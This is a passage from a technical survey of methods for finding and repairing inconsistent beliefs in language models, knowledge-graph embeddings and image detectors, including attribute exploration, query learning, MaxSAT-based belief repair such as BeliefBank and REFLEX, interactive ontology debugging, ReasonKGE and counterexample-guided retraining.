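3. The only known bird is still the swallow, so the program asks whether all birds fly and lay eggs. The expert gives the penguin, which lays eggs but does not fly.
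4. The swallow and the penguin both lay eggs, so the program asks whether all birds lay eggs. The expert accepts the rule.

The table now looks like this:

| Animal | Bird | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | yes | yes | yes |
| Trout | no | no | yes |
| Bat | no | yes | no |
| Bee | no | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no | yes |

The program has no more questions to ask. Three attributes allow 12 rules that infer one attribute from some combination of the other two, or from no condition at all. The table contains counterexamples to ten of them. The remaining rules are "birds lay eggs" and "birds that fly lay eggs", and the program never asks about the second because it follows from the first. With *n* attributes there are *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such rules, so 20 attributes allow more than 10 million, which is far too many to ask about one by one.

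The number of questions also depends on which counterexamples the expert chooses. If the expert had answered the first question with a dog, which has none of the three attributes, the program would still have needed to learn that some flying animals are not birds and some do not lay eggs. If the expert had then given the bee, followed by the bat, the process would have taken five questions instead of four.

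The result is the *canonical base*, which *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) describes as the smallest set of rules that is sound and complete for the chosen attributes. A zoologist's answers produce rules that describe animals. Comparing these with the rules from a language model's answers, which describe what the model has learned about animals, shows which rules the model lacks.

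### Learning a model's rules by querying it

The computer scientist Dana Angluin developed a more general theory of learning from questions in the 1980s. In her framework, a learner tries to identify a hidden set of rules using two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one case, such as a bird that flies but lays no eggs, and asks whether the rules allow it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete set of rules and asks whether it is equivalent to the hidden one. If it isn't, the answer includes a case that one set allows and the other doesn't. In attribute exploration, the learner asks about one rule at a time, so the questions are broader than membership queries and narrower than equivalence queries.

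In 1992 Angluin and colleagues published an efficient algorithm for learning *Horn rules*, which may have any number of conditions but at most one conclusion. The learner starts with no rules, so it allows everything. Suppose the first equivalence query returns a bird that flies but lays no eggs, which the hidden rules forbid. The learner then proposes the rule "birds that fly lay eggs". If the next query returns a bird that neither flies nor lays eggs, the two forbidden cases share only the attribute "bird", so the learner queries whether the hidden rules forbid an animal with that attribute alone. They do, and the learner shortens its rule to "birds lay eggs". The learner drops proposals that are too strict, such as "birds fly", when a query returns a case that the hidden rules allow, such as a penguin.

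*Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (Konev, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner can identify ontologies in two simple rule languages with a manageable number of queries, but only if it can ask both kinds.

A trained network can serve as the teacher. Angluin's earlier algorithm L* learns finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Researchers have used L* to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which also read their input one symbol at a time. Running the network on a sequence answers a membership query.

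*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that extracted Horn rules from four older BERT-family language models. Each case described a person by period of birth, continent, occupation and gender. The program turned each case into a sentence with the pronoun left blank and checked whether the model filled in the "he" or "she" that matched the gender. With up to 200 equivalence queries, every run on every model produced the rules that no nurse is male and that no priest, mathematician, footballer or banker is female. The team did not have to suspect a particular occupation first, although it had chosen ten that already showed a clear bias.

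These rules overstate what the models had learned. For one male nurse, a model gave "she" a probability of 0.79 and "he" 0.07. The translation into logic turns this strong preference into a claim that male nurses do not exist.

A network also can't answer an equivalence query, because checking every possible case would take too long. Blum and colleagues tested random cases instead and treated the proposed rules as correct if they found no disagreement. Random testing can miss rare exceptions. If the rules disagree with the network on 1% of cases, a sample of 100 misses every disagreement 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses them all 5% of the time. Even with sampling, a run with 200 queries took 12 to 16 hours.

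A network's behaviour also may not fit Horn rules. For example, it might treat every animal as either a bird or a fish without specifying which, and no Horn rule can express that. Angluin's algorithm may then add and withdraw the same rules forever. Blum and colleagues proved that their modified version always stops and returns the Horn rules that the network obeys, but in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially.

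### When the answers are unreliable

The basic form of attribute exploration assumes an expert who knows everything about the subject, and a single wrong answer can cause a lasting error. If the expert forgets the bee and accepts that everything that flies and lays eggs is a bird, the program records the rule as true and does not return to it. A false detail in a counterexample is harder to notice. If the expert says that the penguin does not lay eggs, the rule "birds lay eggs" no longer holds in all the known examples, so the program never proposes it.

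Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, used language models as the expert answering the program's questions about rare ataxias, diseases that impair coordination. A question might be whether every such disease that causes tremor and shrinkage of the cerebellum also causes slurred speech. A small language model searched short descriptions of the diseases for a counterexample, and accepted the rule if it found none. Starting from ten symptoms, three models accepted 660 rules in total. Only 76 could be checked against the expert-curated record, and 16% to 27% of those were correct, depending on the model.

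The program treats missing or unclear evidence as a "no", which is the closed-world reading again. If a description doesn't mention slurred speech, the disease becomes a counterexample to any rule that predicts slurred speech, even if patients with the disease have that symptom. The program also doesn't withdraw rules it wrongly accepted. When a later disease contradicts one, it records the contradiction and rechecks the disease's symptoms. In the runs that started from 20 symptoms, it recorded 294 contradictions and made 14 corrections.

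The language models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Current models would make fewer mistakes reading the descriptions, but they still couldn't find symptoms there that the descriptions leave out. When the larger GPT-4o-mini judged all 19,520 pairs of disease and symptom, it found 54% of the links in the curated record, and only 22% of the links it reported were in the record. Yang and Lee attribute much of this mismatch to descriptions that don't mention the symptoms on record.

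One remedy is to let the expert answer "unknown", as *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) does. The program then puts a question mark in the table instead of a guess, which marks the gap until somebody finds the missing fact. This depends on the expert recognising that it does not know the answer, which language models often fail to do.

Asking several experts helps expose mistakes, but combining their answers is risky. Felde and Stumme (2022), in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, argue that merging incompatible answers without knowing which is correct discards some information and introduces new errors. Their method instead looks for the rules the experts share and identifies where they conflict. It does not determine who is wrong. Finding that out may take further questions chosen to distinguish between the rival explanations.

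## Working out which belief is wrong

A conflict between beliefs doesn't show which one is false. To decide, a program needs more evidence, such as the model's confidence in each belief or the answer to a further question.

### Listing the possible repairs

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a description of a system and an observation that conflicts with how the system should behave, then looks for the components whose failure would explain the difference. When the system is a set of beliefs, the components are the individual beliefs. A *diagnosis* is then a set that includes at least one belief from every minimal conflict and has no superfluous members. One diagnosis can still be larger than another.

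With the rules held fixed, the swallow model has two minimal conflicts, {bird, gills} and {bird, fish}. Dropping "bird" resolves both, so {bird} is a diagnosis. Dropping "fish" and "gills" together also resolves both, and dropping only one of them would leave a conflict, so {fish, gills} is a diagnosis too. {bird, fish} is not a diagnosis, because dropping "bird" already resolves both conflicts without dropping "fish".

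The search for further conflicts described earlier also produces the diagnoses. The program starts with the conflict {bird, gills} and tries removing each belief in it. Removing "bird" leaves no conflict, so {bird} is a diagnosis. Removing "gills" leaves the conflict {bird, fish}, so the program has to remove "bird" or "fish" as well. It discards {gills, bird}, which contains the diagnosis {bird}, and keeps {gills, fish}. Reiter's published algorithm for this search could miss some diagnoses. *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) corrects it.

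Large collections of statements can have too many diagnoses for a person to compare. Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues (2011), in *Interactive ontology debugging*, report 1,782 for a transport ontology of only about 1,300 statements. Each diagnosis would make the ontology consistent, but Rodler (2016), in *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics*, warns against picking one arbitrarily, because the repaired versions imply different things. A wrong choice can remove conclusions that users rely on, or leave false ones that cause trouble later.

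### Choosing the cheapest repair

A weighted MaxSAT solver chooses the diagnosis whose denied beliefs have the lowest total weight. If each belief's weight is the model's confidence in it, the total is 0.9 for denying "bird" and 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for denying "fish" and "gills". The solver therefore denies "bird" and keeps "fish" and "gills", which leaves beliefs about the swallow that are consistent but all false.

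Suppose a researcher then asks the model whether a swallow has feathers. The model answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.8, and the researcher adds the rule that anything with feathers is a bird. The solver can no longer reject "bird" without also rejecting "feathers", and the confidences of those two beliefs add up to 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The confidences of "fish" and "gills" still add up to only 1.3, so the solver correctly rejects those two instead.

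The extra question works only if the model's answer is right and fairly confident. If its confidence had been below 0.4, the wrong repair would still have had the lower penalty. A question about scales could even have done harm, because a model that classifies a swallow as a fish might well answer that swallows have scales, which would increase the penalty for the right repair.

Several answers that rest on the same mistake are also counted as independent evidence. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related problem in memory shared by several language-model agents, where a claim can seem well supported because agents have repeated it often. The paper's system applies fixed rules to each new entry and stores both alternatives when the evidence for each is similarly strong.

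The solver's first mistake also came partly from the way it scored the possible repairs. If the confidences are independent probabilities, the chance that "bird" is true and the other two beliefs are false is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042. The right repair was therefore more than twice as probable as the wrong one, even before the question about feathers.

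To find the most probable repair, the solver should set the penalty for denying a belief with confidence *p* to its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The penalty is then 2.20 for "bird" and 1.25 for "fish" and "gills" together. The choice between log odds and raw confidence matters most for beliefs near 0.5, which carry almost no information. Denying one adds almost no penalty with log odds but about 0.5 with raw confidence. However, using log odds relies heavily on the model's confidence being accurate. The penalty for denying a false belief held at 0.99 is 4.6, which is more than the penalty for denying five true beliefs held at 0.7 combined.

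### Choosing the next question

The researcher in this example happened to think of asking about feathers. *Interactive debugging* programs choose such questions automatically. Shchekotykhin and colleagues describe one that works out what would follow from each possible repair, then asks a person a yes/no question whose answer depends on which repair is correct.

For example, suppose that a penguin called Pingu cannot get over the fence around its enclosure, and that an ontology contains four rules:

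- every penguin is a seabird;
- every seabird is a bird;
- every bird can fly;
- everything that can fly can get over the fence.

Together the rules imply that Pingu can get over the fence. Dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so there are four diagnoses. Without evidence that one rule is more likely to be wrong than another, the program gives each diagnosis a probability of 1/4.

The program first asks whether Pingu is a bird, because either answer would leave two candidates. If it asked whether Pingu is a seabird, a "no" would identify the faulty rule at once, but a "yes" is three times as likely and would leave three candidates. The person says that Pingu is a bird, so the rules about penguins and seabirds are not at fault. The program then asks whether Pingu can fly, and the answer "no" shows that "every bird can fly" is the faulty rule.

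The program measures its uncertainty about the diagnoses by their *entropy*, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For a question *Q*, it calculates the entropy it can expect to have left after the answer:

*H*(*Q*) = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) Σⱼ *p*(*D*ⱼ | *v*) log₂ *p*(*D*ⱼ | *v*)

Here *v* is "yes" or "no", and *p*(*D*ⱼ | *v*) is the probability of diagnosis *D*ⱼ after that answer. The expected information from a question is the current entropy minus *H*(*Q*), so the best question has the lowest *H*(*Q*). In the example, the entropy starts at 2 bits, and the question about birds leaves 1 bit, while the question about seabirds leaves 1.19 bits on average.

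When a diagnosis makes no prediction about a question, the program treats both answers as equally likely under that diagnosis. In the swallow example, the repair that denies "bird" predicts that a swallow has no feathers. The repair that denies "fish" and "gills" makes no prediction, because the rule is that whatever has feathers is a bird, not that every bird has feathers. A "yes" therefore rules out the first repair, while a "no" leaves both possible. If the two repairs start out equally likely, the answer provides about 0.3 bits of information on average. Adding the rule that every bird has feathers would raise this to one bit.

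The program can also use knowledge of typical mistakes. For example, people who write ontologies often confuse "some" with "only", so the program gives statements with these words a higher probability of being wrong. If the rule about the fence were as likely to be wrong as the other three rules together, the best first question would be whether Pingu can fly, since both answers would be equally likely.

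Shchekotykhin and colleagues compared the entropy method with a simpler one that ignores the diagnoses' probabilities and tries to halve their number with each question. The entropy method did almost 60% better in some cases. The simpler method could save a question on average when the initial probabilities were badly wrong and few questions were needed. In an ontology with more than 33,000 statements, the entropy method found the right diagnosis in about five questions and 190 seconds. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only a few of the most probable diagnoses at a time, because even nine can be divided in 512 ways.

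The method assumes that the expert always answers correctly. After each answer, the program sets the probability of every diagnosis that predicted the opposite to zero, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct diagnosis. This makes it risky to replace the expert with a language model. A MaxSAT solver handles wrong answers better, because it treats each answer as one more belief that later answers can outweigh.

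### Tracing a false conclusion to a false rule

Sometimes a person already knows that a particular conclusion is false, and the reasoner has a record of how it reached that conclusion. The fault can then be found with Shapiro's debugging method, which works backwards through the proof. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sets out a procedure of this kind:

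1. Find the rule that produced the false conclusion.
2. Ask the person whether each of the rule's conditions is true.
3. If a condition is false, treat it as the new false conclusion and start again.
4. If all the conditions are true, the rule itself is false.

For example, suppose a reasoner concludes that a swallow can breathe underwater. It used the rule that whatever has gills can breathe underwater, but the person says that a swallow has no gills. The reasoner had concluded that a swallow has gills from the rule that every fish has gills, but the person says that a swallow is not a fish. It had concluded that a swallow is a fish from the rule that whatever has a forked tail is a fish. A swallow does have a forked tail, so that rule is false. The procedure can also find false facts, because a stated fact counts as a rule with no conditions.

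The person needs to know about swallows but not how the reasoner works. The number of questions grows with the length of the proof, but in a single chain of steps the program can ask fewer by starting in the middle. If the middle conclusion is true, the fault lies after it, and otherwise there is a fault before it. Repeating this finds a fault in a chain of 1,000 steps with about 10 questions. The conclusion may have a second proof that uses a different false rule, so it is worth running the reasoner again after each correction.

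A similar procedure finds gaps. If the reasoner fails to derive something true, the person looks for a rule that concludes it and whose conditions are all true. The reasoner must be unable to derive at least one of those conditions, so the person repeats the search for that condition. When no suitable rule exists, a fact or rule is missing at that point. For example, if a reasoner has the rule that every bird lays eggs but can't derive that a swallow does, the search leads to the missing fact "a swallow is a bird".

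### BeliefBank

BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues published in 2021, was an early attempt to correct a language model's beliefs with a MaxSAT solver. The test used 85 animals and plants, 12,525 true or false statements about them, and 2,612 rules. The program asked the language model Macaw about the statements in ten batches. After each batch, the solver rechecked all the answers so far and reversed those that clashed too strongly with the others.

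A second mechanism, called feedback, added three earlier beliefs about the same animal or plant to each new question. For example, Macaw originally answered that a swallow has gills, but gave the right answer when the prompt included the statement that swallows are not fish.

The table shows the results after all ten batches. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of accepted statements that were true with the share of true statements that the system accepted. Consistency is 100% minus the violation rate.

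| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0% |

The solver was good at removing false statements that Macaw had labeled true. For instance, Macaw had labeled a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Marking "plant" false would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver marked "vertebrate" false.

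The same calculation sometimes gave the wrong result. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules treated such features as weak evidence for being a cat. Together they outweighed the rule that a rat is not a feline, so the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. Feedback could also spread errors. When the prompt included an earlier wrong answer, that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

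In another small test, a person corrected all the false beliefs stored after the first batch, about six on average, and the program then continued with the solver as before. F1 and consistency each ended two points higher, on top of the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. This suggests that a few early corrections can help correct related beliefs, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

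The test favours the method, because many of the correct answers came from the same rules that the solver used. People labelled only the statements that didn't follow from others, and the researchers used the rules to label the rest. If a rule has an exception, the solver's answer and the label can therefore be wrong in the same way, and the answer is scored as correct. The solver had no access to the labels and could still have reversed the wrong belief in each conflict, so the improvement is not just circular. But some of the rise from 69.3 to 86.6 reflects agreement with the rules, and the paper doesn't show how much.

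### Getting the rules from language models

BeliefBank depended on rules that people had selected by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced these rules with a second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper's system, ConCoRD, applies this model to pairs of possible answers and passes the results to a MaxSAT solver.

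In the paper's example, a model ranks Tbilisi first as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. A second model detects that the two answers contradict each other, and a solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next choice, Kabul. ConCoRD derives its weights from the odds of each answer, so it would also have corrected the beliefs about the swallow without the question about feathers.

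On the BeliefBank data, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4. In the same experiment, the hand-selected rules raised it only to 86.2, even though they had been used to help produce the answer key. This makes it less likely that such gains are only agreement with the key. The two papers' final scores aren't directly comparable, because the same version of Macaw started at 69.3 in one and 83.1 in the other.

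Mitchell and colleagues also dealt with a weakness related to BeliefBank's mistake about the rat. If a belief implies many statements, the solver may mark it false because a few of them appear false, even when most are true. ConCoRD compensates by favouring repairs in which a belief and the statements it implies are all true.

The gains were smaller on questions about photographs. One image model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, and another's rose from 78.4% to 80.4%. ConCoRD could choose only between each model's two most likely answers, so even perfect choices would have raised accuracy only to 82.4% and 88.2%.

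Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, went further and took the rules from the model under test. Their system, REFLEX, prompts the model to explain why each possible answer to a question might be true, then to judge whether the statements in the explanation are true and whether they imply the answer. REFLEX repeats this for the statements themselves and adds the negation of each one, producing a graph that averages more than 350 nodes per question. A MaxSAT solver then makes the graph consistent by reversing beliefs or rejecting rules, choosing the changes with the lowest total penalty.

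One question was about what happens when you heat ice. The model believed that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle, but also that heating ice does not leave a puddle. The solver reversed the last belief, which gave the right answer.

Across three sets of questions, consistency rose from between 86% and 88% to about 96%, but accuracy hardly changed:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
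|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The difference from BeliefBank probably arises because BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge, while REFLEX could only draw on what the model already believed. If the model's strongest beliefs are false, the solver may change a true belief to fit them. In one case, the model correctly answered that river deltas do not always provide fresh water. But it also gave high confidence to the claims that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer.

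The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to produce a rule needed for the right answer, such as that a person can survive with one lung. In another 30%, the solver had left false beliefs uncorrected. About 10% involved false rules. For example, the model reasoned that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Some of the other answers marked wrong were reasonable because the questions were ambiguous.

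### Correcting answers in conversation

Other systems prompt the language model to revise its answer when they find a conflict. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti, 2025) describes a loop that checks answers against an ontology. A small classifier translates each answer into a logical statement, and the ontology reasoner HermiT checks whether the statement contradicts the ontology. If it does, the program puts an explanation of the contradiction into a new prompt. The method treats the ontology as correct, so the error is always in the answer and there are no other diagnoses to compare.

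The evidence for this loop is very limited. The researchers tested four statements about engines, such as "Battery causes failure of oil engine", and HermiT flagged the two that the ontology was meant to exclude. They wrote the corrected replies by hand instead of getting them from a language model. The test shows that the check works on simple sentences, but not that a model would respond well to the explanation.

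Salla and colleagues tested their loop, described earlier, with real models, whose previous answers could also be wrong. When there is a conflict, the model should preferably change its latest answer or weaken the statement taken from it. If two attempts fail, the program replaces the latest answer with "unknown".

The researchers also measured how much it helps to show the model where the conflict is. These are averages over five models:

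| Method | Consistent sets of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No solver | 52% | 77% |
| Replace a conflicting answer with "unknown" | 84% | 78% |
| Ask again without showing the conflict | 88% | 79% |
| Ask again and show the conflict | 91% | 81% |

Most of the gain in consistency comes from detecting the conflict, and showing the model which answers conflict adds three points. Accuracy improves less than consistency, and other methods can match the accuracy gain. With the full repair loop, DeepSeek-R1 answered 85% of the questions correctly, one point less than with majority voting.

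The order of the questions is weak evidence of which answer is wrong, although preferring to change the latest answer keeps the conversation stable. In the example about meeting rooms, the earlier answer, that the two meetings could overlap, was wrong. Letting the program withdraw earlier answers raised the share of consistent sets from 89% to 91%.

Asking a model to reconsider can also make it abandon a belief that it should keep. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tend to change an answer when they lose some of the support for it, even if the answer remains justified. For example, a swallow's feathers are enough to show that it is a bird, so a model that stops believing the swallow lays eggs should still conclude that it is a bird. A solver doesn't make this mistake, because it keeps a conclusion as long as the remaining statements prove it.

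All these systems leave the model's weights unchanged. This avoids the risk that retraining will damage the model's other abilities, and it makes a bad correction easy to undo. But the correction exists only in the surrounding program. Anyone who asks Macaw directly whether a pine is a vertebrate will still get the old answer, and REFLEX builds a new graph for every question, so it doesn't carry corrections over to the next one. To change the model itself, engineers have to train it on the corrected cases or use a method such as semantic loss, which penalises it during training for breaking the rules.

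## Retraining on the failures a reasoner finds

Training a model on corrected cases can also change its answers to cases that nobody checked. A model trained not to place one company inside a person may stop making that mistake with other companies, but it may also change answers that were right.

### The counterexample-guided loop

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on the available data.
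2. Search for cases in which it breaks a rule or gives a wrong answer.
3. Work out the right answer for each case.
4. Add the corrected cases, and others like them, to the training data.
5. Retrain, test the model on old cases as well as new ones, and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the search finds no more failures or becomes too expensive. If a verifier does the searching, the loop can end with a proof that no failures remain. The loop comes from program synthesis, where a computer writes a program to meet a specification and uses each counterexample to improve the next attempt. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) treats a neural network as the program being written.

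Step 3 can be the hardest, because a contradiction shows that something is false but not what the right answer is. An image generator can supply the answer if it placed the objects itself. In a knowledge graph, engineers can trust the stored facts and label any prediction that contradicts them as false. Sometimes the only reliable source is the real system. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) uses the loop to extend a program that checks computer networks. Language-model agents edit the code, and simulated or emulated routers provide the right answer for each test. The agents first followed the published standard for choosing routes, but the tests showed that the routers applied two of the tie-breaking rules in the opposite order.

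Step 4 adds similar cases because one corrected example in a training set of a million facts rarely changes the model much. A model that learns to reject "Bosch is located in John" may still predict "Bosch is located in Bob", and the search would have to find the same mistake again for every person in the graph. It is more efficient to find out why the first prediction was wrong and add others that are wrong for the same reason. A minimal conflict gives that reason, since it contains only the facts needed to produce the contradiction.

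### ReasonKGE

Knowledge-graph models learn by comparing true triples with false ones, called *negatives*. Training raises the score of each true triple until it exceeds the scores of its negatives by a set margin. Engineers usually create negatives by replacing part of a true triple at random, as IterE does, but this sometimes produces another true triple.

An ontology can show that some triples are false, provided its rules and the stored facts are correct. But checking every possible triple would take too long. Yago3-10, a graph with about 123,000 entities and 37 relations, allows more than 500 billion. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Ontological Reasoning* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2021) introduced ReasonKGE, which checks only triples that the model predicts.

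In their example, the graph records that John is a person, lives in Germany and is a friend of Bob, that Bob is a person, and that Bosch is a company. The ontology has a rule that things can be located only in locations, and another that no person is a location. ReasonKGE works as follows:

1. **Train.** The model trains on random negatives for 100 passes through the data.
2. **Predict.** For each training triple, the program hides the object and takes the model's top-ranked answer that is not already in the training data. It does the same for the subject. Suppose the model predicts that Bosch is located in John.
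3. **Check.** A reasoner combines the prediction with the ontology and the facts that share an entity with it, which here means facts about Bosch or John. The prediction implies that John is a location, but John is a person, so there is a contradiction.
4. **Explain.** The reasoner extracts a minimal conflict, which contains the prediction, the fact that John is a person, and the two rules. Where John lives and who his friends are play no part.
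5. **Generalise.** The program looks for other entities that match the facts about John in that conflict. Bob is also a person, so "Bosch is located in Bob" becomes another negative. Nobody else in the graph matches everything recorded about John, so without the explanation this step would have found no one.
6. **Retrain.** The model trains for another 100 passes with these negatives, and the program returns to step 2.

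Checking only nearby facts can miss conflicts when two names refer to the same person, as with Bob and Bobby earlier. ReasonKGE avoids this by using a rule language that cannot express that two names mean the same thing. For this language, Jain and colleagues prove that the local check gives the same result as checking the whole graph, if the graph was consistent beforehand. They also prove that every generalised triple contradicts the ontology.

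When a prediction conflicts with the ontology and the stored facts, ReasonKGE always treats the prediction as the error. Suppose an ontology wrongly stated that no organisation is a location. If the model correctly predicted that a library is located in a university, ReasonKGE would label the prediction false and train the model to reject it.

#### What retraining achieved

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy by *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). To calculate it, a researcher hides one entity in each test triple, has the model rank the candidates, and divides 1 by the rank of the right answer, then averages the results over all the triples. If the right answers for three triples rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

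They compared ReasonKGE with training on random negatives and with an earlier method that uses an ontology to prepare a fixed list of negatives before training. Each method made 300 passes through the data. The table shows the results for TransE, the simple model that adds lists of numbers. The lower rows give the share of TransE's top-ranked subjects that contradicted the ontology.

| Measure and graph | Random negatives | Precomputed negatives | ReasonKGE |
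|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, Yago3-10 | 0.226 | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| MRR, LUBM3U | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| MRR, DBpedia15K | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Inconsistent subjects, Yago3-10 | 7.5% | 62.9% | 7.5% |
| Inconsistent subjects, LUBM3U | 16.9% | 42.8% | 3.7% |
| Inconsistent subjects, DBpedia15K | 31.1% | 40.1% | 21.7% |

On Yago3-10, precomputed negatives account for almost nine-tenths of the gain in MRR, so targeting the model's own mistakes added little to its accuracy. Targeting them mattered much more for consistency, because the precomputed negatives made the top-ranked subjects less consistent on all three graphs. Jain and colleagues argue that a fixed list can omit the mistakes a particular model makes. That explains why a list might not improve consistency, but not why it would reduce it. They had to reconstruct the earlier method from an incomplete description, so the original may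 work better than their version.

ReasonKGE removed most of the inconsistent subjects on LUBM3U, an artificial graph about universities, but on DBpedia15K more than a fifth of TransE's top-ranked subjects remained inconsistent. For ComplEx, another knowledge-graph model, the rate fell only from 48.8% to 34.4%. ReasonKGE retrained each model only twice and corrected only its top-ranked answers, so more rounds might reduce these rates further.

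Reporting both MRR and consistency is useful because they detect different errors. As Diliso points out in *Towards Semantically Enriched Knowledge Graph Embedding through Ontology Axiom Integration*, MRR does not show whether a model's wrong answers are sensible. A model that suggests "dog" as someone's occupation gets the same score as one that suggests the wrong profession. A consistency check detects the first error but not the second.

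### Choosing better negatives

Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) later pointed out, in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, that random negatives mix contradictory statements with undecided ones. Training lowers the scores of both, although the undecided statements include the new facts the model is supposed to discover. A model consistent with the ontology would rank provable statements highest, undecided ones next and contradictory ones last.

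They tested three models, each with four types of rule, on a small ontology about pizza. In all 12 combinations, training only on contradictory negatives produced fewer ordering errors than training only on random ones. The improvement ranged from almost nothing to 13 percentage points. In most combinations the models still misordered more than 43% of the test sets, each containing one statement of each kind. Random scores would misorder 83%, so the models had learned something about the ordering, but not enough to filter out impossible statements reliably. MRR got worse in six of the 12 combinations.

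Suitable negatives can be hard to find in sufficient numbers. Training may call for 40 per true triple, and when a selective method finds fewer, software commonly adds random ones to reach the total. *PyKEEN-NSX* (Diliso, Fanizzi and d'Amato, 2026) measured how often this happens. On one graph, a method that used only entities already linked to the same subject or object by a different relation found too few negatives for 99% of the triples. With random negatives added, its MRR was 0.674, close to the 0.686 for entirely random negatives. Another method, which found too few for only 16% of the triples, had an MRR of 0.370. A selective method can therefore appear to work well because random negatives have largely replaced its own.

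The MRR of 0.370 is probably low because the right answer has to outrank every other entity in the graph, including absurd ones, and a model that sees mostly plausible negatives is rarely trained to reject them.

Sousa (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements*, avoids treating missing facts as false by using explicit false statements. One model trains on true statements and another on false ones, and each helps choose the other's negative examples. To make a negative example from the fact that Mozart was a composer, the program tries other occupations and picks the one that the model trained on false statements rates most plausible. For Wikidata, the false statements come from a statistical method. If most similar people have an attribute on record and one person doesn't, the method may infer that the person lacks it, so a true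 but unrecorded fact can still be labeled false.

### Failures in generated driving scenes

Dreossi and colleagues applied the loop to a neural network that detects cars in pictures. Their generator pastes one to three cars onto a road scene and varies the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the generator places the cars, every picture comes with a correct label.

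The team trained the detector on 1,500 pictures. On 750 test pictures, it had about 98% precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) and 98% recall (the share of cars it found). The team then searched for pictures on which precision or recall fell below 75%. On a mixed set of these failures, precision averaged 64% and recall 76%.

A random search found only 103 such failures in 10,000 pictures, or about 1%, which fits the detector's high score on the ordinary test. Most training pictures would therefore have done little to correct the detector's remaining weaknesses.

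The team added 750 failures to the training set and tested the retrained detector on other failures. For comparison, they trained another detector with ordinary augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing pictures. Ordinary augmentation raised precision by 4.9 percentage points and recall by 4.5. Adding failures raised precision by 14 to 16 points and recall by 6 to 15, depending on the search method. Some of this gain may come from the added pictures being new rather than from their being failures. The team could have checked this by training another detector with 750 new pictures that the original detector already handled correctly.

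#### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues recorded the features of each failure in an *error table* like the one in VerifAI, with columns such as car model, background, brightness and position. In one set of 500 failures, a forest road with a white car facing away and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. The team concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. To support this, they would also need to know how often the same combination appeared in pictures the detector handled correctly.

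For numerical features, the program finds the combination along which the failures vary most. The paper interprets the result inconsistently. It first says that a high value for a feature means the feature hardly matters, but then treats high values for brightness and position as evidence that the detector is sensitive to them.

The tables still made the search more productive. When the team focused on the backgrounds, cars and settings identified using the table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 with a random search. Much of this gain was possible without a table, since a search that spread its samples evenly found 287. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen with the table gave about the same accuracy as retraining on 750 failures from the random search.

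The team also repeated the loop. Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They describe the growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. The longer searches suggest that failures were becoming rarer, but they could not prove that none remained because they only sampled pictures. All the pictures were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would perform on real roads.

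#### More realistic scenes

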